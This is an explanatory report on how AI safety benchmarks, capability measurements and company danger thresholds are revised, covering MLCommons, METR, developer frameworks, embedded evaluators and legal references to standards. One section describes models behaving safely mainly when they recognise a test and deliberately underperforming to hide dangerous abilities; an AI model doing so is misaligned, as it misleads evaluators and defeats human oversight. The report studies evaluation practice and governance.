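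The main benchmark's prompts will change too. In April, MLCommons (2026) described a system for replacing them and planned to build its first parts during the year. The system will use statistics on each prompt to decide when to remove it, for example if it stops separating safer models from less safe ones or duplicates what another prompt measures. After each change, the system will check the balance across the 12 hazards and the range of difficulty, and request new prompts to fill any gaps. Every prompt will have a record of who wrote it, when and why.

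These statistics suit a ranking better than a safety test. Prompts that every model passes or every model fails don't help rank the models. But a prompt that all current models pass could still catch a future model that has lost the safeguard, and one that they all fail may be the most important in the set. MLCommons would benefit from keeping some of both. Checking the balance across 12 hazards also can't reveal a hazard outside those 12, so someone still has to watch for new kinds of harm.

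The plan also changes the grading. Qualified people will review cases where the AI grader's result is uncertain, and MLCommons will report how much of the prompt set people have checked. MLCommons cites Messing (2026), in which disagreement between graders over individual items caused 44% to 61% of the total variation in safety measurements. Human review should therefore improve accuracy more than adding prompts would, though reviewers may disagree too.

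MLCommons has some evidence that its approach works. It cites an assessment using BenchRisk, a framework for judging the quality of benchmarks, in which AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity. The median for the 26 benchmarks assessed was 5. MLCommons still expects AILuminate to degrade if nobody maintains it.

### METR's tasks run out

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It can help rule out some risks, because a model that can manage only short tasks is unlikely to carry out a long and dangerous project alone. METR first published these estimates in March 2025 and has had to revise them several times as models improved.

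In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced version 1.0 of its task set with version 1.1. It revised 53 tasks, removed 15 and added 73, which raised the total from 170 to 228. Most of the revised or removed tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that models could exploit. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

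METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the old version. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the test setup, and some were too far behind to affect the trend. The table gives some of the results in minutes.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
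| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, but old models now looked weaker and recent ones stronger, so progress looked faster. For models since 2023, the horizon's estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises growth over a year from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

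METR also switched its testing software from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To measure the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. With Inspect, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Much of the difference could be chance, but o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better with Vivaria. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same horizons with either program, so the switch explains little of the overall revision. Still, the record of an Inspect result should identify the software, the version of the tasks, and the tools and prompts used with the model.

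In March 2026 METR revised its estimates again, without new tasks or runs, to correct a mistake in how it fitted curves to the results. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. Estimates for the best models had become more sensitive to curve-fitting choices because few tasks were still hard for those models.

In a February progress report, METR (2026) called the larger suite nearly saturated. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. The upper bound matters more for anyone trying to rule out danger, because the test couldn't exclude a time horizon of 66 hours. On 8 May, METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons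 of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The figures for how long people take on tasks in the new suite are mostly estimates, because paying experts to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive.

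One of the new tasks bears on whether AI systems could update such tests themselves. METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This may soon change. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it.

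METR's time horizon trend is useful for forecasting, but a rule that applies at, say, 24 hours needs a more precise measurement. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human task times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people typically differ, each model's horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 16 hours could mean anything from 7 to 37 hours.

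Equal increases in the time horizon also don't always mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

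The horizon may also overstate what models can do outside the test. Faisal cites the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of real tasks their models could complete 80% of the time. He got about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. In a rule-out test, overstating ability causes false alarms, which are safer than false reassurance but can still lead to needless restrictions.

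Readers can trace these changes because METR's website shows versions 1.0 and 1.1 side by side with a dated list of updates, and METR publishes its analysis code and data. But in August 2026 the page still listed no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. METR says it has limited capacity, and one evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

### Why most developers leave their tests alone

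MLCommons and METR have staff and a continuing reason to maintain their tests, but many other safety benchmarks come from people who move on to other work. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks from universities and companies for *Between Rigor and Reality*. Only one regularly updated a benchmark. The other four had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to.

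Developers' main reasons for not updating their benchmarks were cost and a lack of incentives. One had meant to keep improving a benchmark but never learned whether anyone was using it. Another, who worked on mental health, found it hard to obtain new data and had needed several rounds of labelling and group discussions to get clinical experts to agree on what counted as harm. A new version would mean repeating much of that work.

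The developers knew that threats change. One mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, and another described online communities inventing new ways around safeguards. But they worried more about leaked questions and saturation. The developer who made updates assumed that public prompts would soon end up in training data, and estimated an expiry date for each set of prompts.

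The developers in industry described very different tests inside companies, based on user logs, complaints and *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. One developer called these tests an ecosystem that "constantly adapts". None described using published benchmarks for these decisions. Internal tests can respond to a new threat within days of its appearing in the logs. But outsiders rarely see these tests, and wouldn't know if a company dropped one because its model did badly.

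Five interviews can't show how common any of this is. Li and colleagues recruited the interviewees through professional contacts and social media, and even in a random sample, one updater out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. The reasons are more informative than the count because they suggest a plausible cycle in which developers who hear nothing from users have little reason to update a benchmark, and an outdated benchmark attracts fewer users. Li and colleagues suggest that an outside body such as the US standards agency NIST could collect user feedback and pass it on.

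### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a safety test can behave well on it and differently elsewhere, whereas recognising a mathematics test helps little unless the model has memorised the answers. This difference in behaviour doesn't require any intention to deceive. Training on a public safety test, or on similar prompts, can teach a model to be careful mainly when a request is worded like the test.

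Suppose a model behaves safely 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 90% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of the prompts in an old public test, it will score about 97%. If it recognises only 20% of a fresh set, it will score about 92%. The lower score is closer to how the model behaves in ordinary use, though the test's owner might think the new prompts were harder.

A model might recognise a rule-out test and do badly on purpose, so that it appears to lack a dangerous ability. METR could read Mythos 5.1's reasoning while testing it. This gives testers a chance to notice such behaviour, but a model may not write down everything that affects its answers.

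Hiding the prompts stops a model from memorising them, but the model may still recognise a test prompt when it reads one. If contractors write thousands of prompts to the same specification, as they did for AILuminate 1.0, a model may recognise the style of a prompt it has never seen. MLCommons plans to recruit a wider range of contributors, including members of the public, partly so that the wording varies more naturally.

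The way prompts reach a model can also reveal to its provider that they are tests. Thousands of requests for harmful material would set off the provider's abuse detection, so MLCommons arranges approved channels with providers. A provider then knows which requests are tests and could in principle apply stricter filters to them. Sending a small sample of the same prompts through ordinary accounts would help detect this.

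### Who may read the hidden prompts?

In August 2026, Google DeepMind piloted "double-blind" evaluations, in which an outside evaluator tested a Gemini model inside a protected computing environment. Google DeepMind (2026) says that Google could not see the evaluator's prompts and the evaluator could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. This lets an evaluator reuse sensitive prompts, such as those about cyberattacks, with much less risk that they leak into training.

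It doesn't show whether the prompts are any good. Secrecy could hide faults, as with FrontierMath, and the consequences could be worse in a safety test. For example, the grader might accept dangerous answers as harmless. Publishing every prompt would expose such errors, but it might also show attackers which requests work.

As a compromise, MLCommons publishes its method but keeps the official prompts private. Outsiders can examine the criteria for choosing prompts and try the practice set, but they can't check whether a particular hidden prompt is realistic or whether the grader marked the answer correctly. An auditor with no model in the test could check both for a random sample of prompts and answers, and publish the error rate without revealing the prompts.

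## Who may change the danger thresholds in a company's safety framework?

For the most part, the company itself may change the thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each write the framework that determines which findings should delay a model or require stronger protections, and each can rewrite it. Laws in some places require a company to publish its revisions, and directors review some revisions, but nobody outside the three companies appears to have the power to block one.

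### Who has to agree

When Anthropic adopted its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, changes needed the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic's public log of revisions (2026) mentions no change to this rule since then. Because the rule requires only consultation, the board could approve a new threshold even if the Trust objected.

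The Trust has more power over some individual decisions. If Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model partly by its *marginal risk*, the danger it adds when rivals' models already exist, both the board and the Trust must approve, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

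OpenAI has two overlapping documents, and its "High" and "Critical" thresholds are in the one called the *Preparedness Framework*. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. This process does not cover changes to the thresholds themselves.

The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, does include a written procedure for edits. The company wrote the document to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The advisory group, several department heads or the executives can propose a change. The legal department runs the process, in which outsiders have no vote, and determines which updates are necessary. Material changes then go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight", which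 doesn't clearly include the power to reject them.

OpenAI's Head of Preparedness is one of the people who can propose a change to the thresholds. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remains. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI has lost a team that might have argued for stricter thresholds.

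*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks, records that Google DeepMind replaced the names of three councils in its framework with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Readers of the new text can't tell which people that means.

Rival companies have more formal influence than any independent outsider. Since 2025 OpenAI has allowed itself to adjust its own safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider marginal risk relative to competitors when it decides on a release. A careless rival can therefore weaken what a threshold requires in practice, even if nobody edits the threshold.

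### How Anthropic's research threshold moved

The threshold for AI that automates AI research shows how much the wording matters. Anthropic has changed it several times since 2025.

| Version | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two levels: AI can fully automate entry-level AI research, or can dramatically speed up the growth of effective computing power |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
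| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same, but Anthropic specifies that it means progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| In force in November 2026, after another revision in July | A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress |

Replacing the whole research staff is a much higher bar than automating entry-level work. Anthropic called the April edit a clarification, and the old wording was ambiguous, but the company chose the reading that is harder to meet. It is harder because doubling researchers' productivity would usually fall short of doubling progress, which also depends on computing power.

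The current wording is stricter in another way, because Anthropic can cross the threshold by expecting a doubling before it sees one. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold according to its system card, dated a day earlier. The two statements can both be true because the system card covers only that model, while the filing is about the company's direction.

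Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that view. When estimates are this close to the threshold, small choices that Anthropic makes about the baseline or the data can decide the result.

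Anthropic also decides much of what happens after the threshold is met. Its plans for this stage include recording critical development work, looking for threats from both staff and AI systems, and testing alignment more systematically. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other companies don't. In November, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

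### Why companies revise their limits

The companies argue first that the early thresholds were partly guesses. Anthropic's original policy, for example, called for a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up of a model. When Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year, it found that its methods couldn't predict reliably enough to establish such a margin. It had also replaced the specified tests of autonomy with ones it considered better, though the policy could be read as requiring a formal revision first.

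Evaluation has also become harder as models have improved. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had crossed its entry-level research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. A policy that depends on a clear yes or no works badly when evaluators can conclude only that a model has probably not crossed a threshold.

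The third argument is that if one company pauses and its rivals don't, the cautious company falls behind and the dangerous model may arrive anyway. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February, therefore removed its general promise to pause alone. Anthropic instead promises to delay when it has a significant lead and could not otherwise make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The new version also introduced regular risk reports and a "roadmap" of safety goals.

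OpenAI makes a similar argument for shared limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company propose that all developers prove their safeguards at successive thresholds, which would spread the burden of caution. The proposal leaves the exact threshold open, and OpenAI expects the limits to change as confidence in safety grows, so someone would still need the authority to set and revise them.

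### Do the limits loosen as models approach them?

Critics mainly worry that a company will keep a limit only until it becomes a constraint. Some of Anthropic's record fits this. It released Version 3.0 of its policy two weeks after saying it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached the old research threshold. Anthropic explained that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". It meant this as candour about promises it might be unable to keep, but changing limits before reaching them is also close to what critics describe.

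In a smaller example from 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days late. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Its argument that rushing makes tests worse is sensible, but a deadline is weak if the company can relax it after missing it.

OpenAI drew criticism for similar reasons when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing one with "critical" risk if a rival had already released something similar. Experts were divided, and several praised OpenAI for publishing the update voluntarily. OpenAI said the change simplified its levels to two, each tied to specific commitments. Models rated High need sufficient safeguards before release, and those rated Critical also need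 them during development.

Events in 2026 count against the simplest version of the criticism. In August, OpenAI determined that its coming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused two weeks of training for deployment and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation on 1 September, the first time the company had placed a model at that level. OpenAI could have moved the threshold first, but it applied the old one even though this delayed its training.

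OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were reaching thresholds that were mostly hypothetical in 2023. It doesn't appear to have published a finished replacement. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, offers initial guidelines for documenting why a training run is safe, and reports that a framework to codify them is still in progress. OpenAI's staff will be writing the new thresholds when they already have a Critical model, so they will know which wording would constrain it.

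### How many changes can a reader find?

Individual examples can't show whether loosening is typical. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to measure it in September 2026. The study collected the public safety frameworks of 12 developers, seven of which had issued more than one labelled version. It then compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, tracing 710 commitments in three steps:

1. Match each commitment in the earlier version with its counterpart in the later one, and list any new commitments.
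2. Decide whether a change is *material*, meaning that it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the company discloses or what happens as a result.
3. Check whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

The account could be a list of changes, an announcement or a *redline*, which is a copy with every edit marked. Many accounts mention an area but not what changed in it, so Zhu reports a strict rate, which counts such changes as silent, and a lenient rate, which doesn't.

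| Change | The company's account | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta stopped ruling out the release of high-risk models and now allows it with sufficient mitigations | States the change | Announced | Announced |
| Microsoft will discuss improving its framework at least every 12 months instead of every six | "Adjusting the update cadence" | Silent | Not silent |
| OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling external research and government access | Nothing | Silent | Silent |

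Eight of the pairs had an account, and together they contained 392 material changes. The companies clearly announced 140 of these, partly announced 134 and left out the other 118. The silent share is 64% by the strict definition (252 of 392) and 30% by the lenient one (118 of 392).

The other four pairs came from xAI, which published no account, and Zhu leaves them out of both rates. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the rates to 71% and 43%. The study also excludes Anthropic's redlined revisions, because a redline shows every edit. Zhu traced one of them in full and found only five material changes, so including it would barely affect the result.

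Longer explanations didn't necessarily identify a larger share of the changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 has more than 14,000 words but clearly identifies only 28 of 86 material changes, while Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 has 358 words and identifies 14 of 27. Across the eight pairs, accounts with more separate items tended to omit less, but that sample is too small to establish this firmly.

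Zhu also found that 75% of changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, the share falls to 48% of all material changes. Counting commitments can't show whether the frameworks became weaker or stricter overall, because a new promise to publish a report may not make up for a lost promise to pause.

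By the strict definition, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. By the lenient definition, the figures were 33% and 30%, so companies were about equally likely to omit the two kinds of change altogether. The strict figures differ more because companies more often left the direction of the change unclear when they mentioned a weakened area. Zhu doesn't infer that companies meant to hide anything, and the people who write these accounts may just be more interested in what they have added.

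### The missing "2x"

Small changes in wording can matter, as in Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research. In version 2.0, from February 2025, a model crossed the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, from September 2025, a model must have "been used" to accelerate progress substantially "from historical rates".

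Suppose progress is now 2.2 times as fast as in 2020–2024. That exceeds the old wording's example of a substantial acceleration. Under the new wording, the company could compare with a more recent period instead. If progress in that period was already 1.5 times as fast as in 2020–2024, the acceleration would be only 1.47-fold (2.2 ÷ 1.5), and the company could reasonably dispute whether that was substantial.

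The company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu classifies the change as partly announced, because a reader of the announcement would know that the definitions had changed but not that this one no longer included a number. The change therefore counts as silent only in the strict rate.

Google DeepMind could fairly reply that "e.g." made the figure an example, not a limit, and Zhu's own rules treat lists introduced by "e.g." as illustrative. Dropping "can" weakens the threshold more clearly, because a model that is able to speed up research no longer counts until somebody has used it that way. Even an illustrative number is useful to outsiders. METR could argue with Anthropic about whether 1.97 was close enough to 2 only because Anthropic's policy included a number.

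### How far to trust the study

AI models did much of the coding. Anthropic's Claude helped classify all 710 commitments, and Zhu, who had written the coding rules and held the hypothesis being tested, decided the disputed cases. Zhu first checked 244 commitments individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45. Zhu then re-examined 249 commitments where repeated runs of Claude disagreed with the earlier verdicts. No other person coded the documents independently.

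After the re-examination, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Two other Claude models, given a sample of 50, agreed well with Zhu on what had changed but less well on whether the company had announced it. Agreement on that question was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667. They mostly differed over whether a change was announced or partly announced.

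The result also depends on what counts as one change. If all the changes in a section count as one, and announcing any of them counts as announcing them all, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. There is also a conflict of interest, because Anthropic's models judged revisions by several companies including Anthropic, whose two revisions supply 165 of the 392 changes. The verdicts show no obvious favouritism, since Anthropic's version 3.0 has a strict rate of 67%, slightly above average.

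The comparison between weakenings and strengthenings is the least certain of the main findings. It holds in seven of the eight pairs, but OpenAI's pair has only two strengthenings and the pair for Anthropic's version 3.0 has four. These are too few to conclude that those companies announce strengthenings more readily than weakenings. The broader finding, that readers can't rely on a company's summary to learn what changed, holds in every version of the calculation.

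### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that developers should have to list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text. For Google DeepMind's research threshold, the entry might read:

- "Can or has been used" becomes "has been used": weaker.
- The example of a twofold acceleration is gone: weaker.
- The comparison period changes from 2020–2024 to an unspecified one: direction unclear.

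This would take a developer very little work, since whoever drafts a new version has to compare it with the old one anyway. A redline provides the same information automatically, and Zhu would accept one as enough. But it also marks every corrected comma and doesn't show whether a commitment became stronger or weaker. A list and a redline together would be better, because readers could check the redline for changes missing from the list.

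The developer would still judge which changes are material. Anthropic said version 3.1 made two minor updates that did not significantly change the policy's substance, along with smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu counted four weakened commitments and one new one among 61. The two accounts may be compatible, because a change can be material to one commitment and minor for the whole policy. An outside auditor could check such judgements only if the old versions remain available.

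Anthropic has a mixed record of keeping old versions of its safety documents public. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the old wording of each safety goal that the company completes or substantially changes, with dates and an explanation. But Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier versions of its separate compliance framework, so readers could see a list of changes but couldn't check it against the earlier texts.

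A duty to list changes would mainly help customers, journalists and regulators object in time. Listing a change doesn't prevent it. Meta stated openly that it had replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations", and the new rule stayed in place.

### What embedded evaluators can test and publish

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions they publish. However, it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees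 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) explains that each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

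The difference in scope could matter as much as the right to publish. An evaluator with an employee's access may come across evidence that nobody thought to offer. An evaluator with an agreed scope can choose how to investigate a question, but must negotiate which questions to ask. If a company keeps a subject out of every agreement, evaluators may have nothing to publish about it and no redaction to disclose.

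Redaction is a weaker form of control because METR can disclose that material was withheld, as it did with its October assessment. But the material METR couldn't share includes forecasts for future models. Five days after METR published that assessment, Anthropic declared its research threshold met based on what it expected from future models. METR has seen some of the relevant forecasts, but the public can't judge whether they support the decision.

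Neither arrangement appears to let evaluators change a threshold or overrule a company's decision about whether it has crossed one. They can disagree in public, as METR has. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. In November METR accepted that the risk from the July models had been low but questioned whether those models were still below the threshold. Anthropic's own announcement came five days later, but the company had already warned investors on 2 November that it might meet the threshold imminently, so the timing doesn't show that METR's criticism changed the company's mind.

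## What power do laws and standards bodies have to change evaluation criteria?

A law can set a danger threshold instead of leaving it to a company, but then somebody in government has to keep it up to date. Legislatures seldom write technical tests. They usually refer to a test or standard that another body maintains, and the wording of that reference determines who can change what the law requires.

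### "This edition" or "the latest edition"

A law can cite one version of a standard, which is called a *dated reference*. It can also adopt whichever version is current, which is called an *open-ended reference*. Suppose a law required extra security for any model with a time horizon above three hours (180 minutes), as measured by METR. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on version 1.0 of METR's tasks and 214 minutes on version 1.1. If the law cited version 1.0, GPT-5 would remain exempt, although METR has since repaired or removed dozens of those tasks. If it cited the latest version, GPT-5 would have become subject to the requirement in January 2026 because METR, a private nonprofit, updated its test, and legislators would not have voted on the change.

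American courts have dealt with this problem in cases about injured workers. A Pennsylvania law of 1996 had doctors rate a worker's impairment using "the most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association (AMA). Workers rated below 50% moved from total to partial disability benefits, which stopped after 500 weeks. The guide was in its fourth edition when the law passed, and the AMA issued a fifth in 2001 and a sixth in 2008. Mary Ann Protz, who had injured her knee at work, was rated 10% impaired under the sixth. She challenged the law's reference to the latest edition, and the state's Supreme Court ruled in her favour in 2017 in *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (reproduced by FindLaw).

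The court held that the legislature had given its power to make law to the AMA. The AMA could have written a formula that put nearly every worker above 50%, or nearly every worker below it, and could have issued a new edition every ten years or every ten weeks. The law set no policy for the AMA to follow and did not require it to hold hearings, take public comments or give reasons. The court had no reason to think the AMA had abused this freedom, but considered that irrelevant.

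Protz's employer argued that the legislature had made a policy choice to use the most up-to-date medical knowledge. *Dissenting Opinion* (Baer, 2017) also defended the law. The majority called the employer's argument circular, because it would let a legislature justify giving away any power by deciding to do so. The majority also doubted that the guide was purely medical knowledge, since impairment ratings depend partly on value judgements. The distinction between facts and value judgements also matters for AI tests, because correcting a wrong answer in a chemistry test is mostly factual, while deciding how much help with a weapon is too much depends largely on a value judgement.

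The court struck down the whole section of the law. In 2018 the legislature replaced it with a dated reference, and according to the Pennsylvania Medical Society, doctors must now use the second printing of the sixth edition, from April 2009. Protz's 10% rating came from that same edition, so future workers in her position gained little. But elected legislators have now chosen the edition, and only they can replace it when it becomes outdated.

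Other authorities have accepted open-ended references. New Mexico's Supreme Court upheld one to the same guide in 1996. A US Labor Department appeals board did so in 2020 for a federal law covering harbour workers, according to WorkCompWriter (2021), a legal blog. Even in Pennsylvania, Saylor limited his agreement in *Concurring Opinion* (2017) to cases without continuing review by the legislature or an agency.

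Alaska has a form of continuing review. When a new edition of the guide appears, a state board must hold a public meeting within 90 days to choose the date it takes effect (WorkCompWriter, *The AMA is on another collision course with Protz*, 2020). This gives people notice and a chance to object, but it is not clear that the board can reject the edition.

US federal agencies may use only dated references in their regulations, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits a reference to the approved edition. To adopt a new version, an agency has to amend its regulation, which can mean publishing a proposal and inviting comments. ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describes ways to reduce the delay. Agency staff can take part in revising the standard so that they know what changes are coming, and the agency can use a faster procedure for uncontroversial updates.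 It can also decline to penalise companies that follow a newer version it considers at least as good.

That last option would be of limited use for AI safety tests because it lets developers switch to a harder test but doesn't let the agency make a careless developer switch.

ACUS also recommends that Congress create a shortcut for adopting revised standards. Anyone affected could petition an agency to adopt one, listing the changes and their costs and benefits. The agency would publish the petition and take comments before deciding. The petition would spare the agency much of the work of finding and explaining the changes. For AI, though, the developers being tested would often be best able to prepare a petition, and they would have little reason to ask for a stricter test.

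### How the EU can move its own threshold

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, update one important threshold. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" count as posing systemic risk and carry extra safety duties. The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) times the tokens of training text. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters would fall just short of the threshold with 15 trillion tokens (9 × 10²⁴) and exceed it with 20 trillion (1.2 × 10²⁵).

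The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the model's size, its training data and the computation used, and the annex also covers benchmark results and the number of users.

Article 51 instructs the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52* separately lets it update the criteria in Annex XIII. In both cases it uses a *delegated act*, a rule that the Commission makes under powers granted by the legislature. The procedure is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*:

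1. The Commission consults experts chosen by each member state.
2. It adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.
3. Parliament or the Council can object within three months, and either can extend this period by another three.
4. The act takes effect if neither objects. It can take effect sooner if both say they won't.

Parliament or the Council can block a new threshold set by the Commission but can't rewrite it. A single government can't block one, because the Council needs a qualified majority to object. Either body can also revoke the Commission's power to set thresholds at any time. The current grant of power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

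Companies can contest how the rule applies to them but can't veto it, so a poorly placed threshold does less harm to those with good lawyers. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet the condition, and can argue that the model is an exception. If the Commission has designated a model using the annex, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

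This arrangement answers most of the Pennsylvania court's objections, because the legislature chose the policy, the Commission has to act within it, and elected politicians can stop a change. But the Commission can also do nothing. On 27 July 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force, the official text still gave the original figure of 10²⁵. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

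The threshold has become outdated in two opposite ways. Computing power is cheaper, so models well behind the best ones now cross it, even though the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But algorithms have also improved. If they halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, a model that needed 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would need only 5 × 10²⁴ in 2026, and the presumption would no longer apply to it even though its abilities were the same.

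Raising the threshold would fix only the first problem and would make the second worse. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. A higher threshold could be reasonable if the Commission used Annex XIII to catch dangerous models below it. But according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed the threshold review among the Commission's priorities for 2026 and gave the systemic-risk criteria lower priority.

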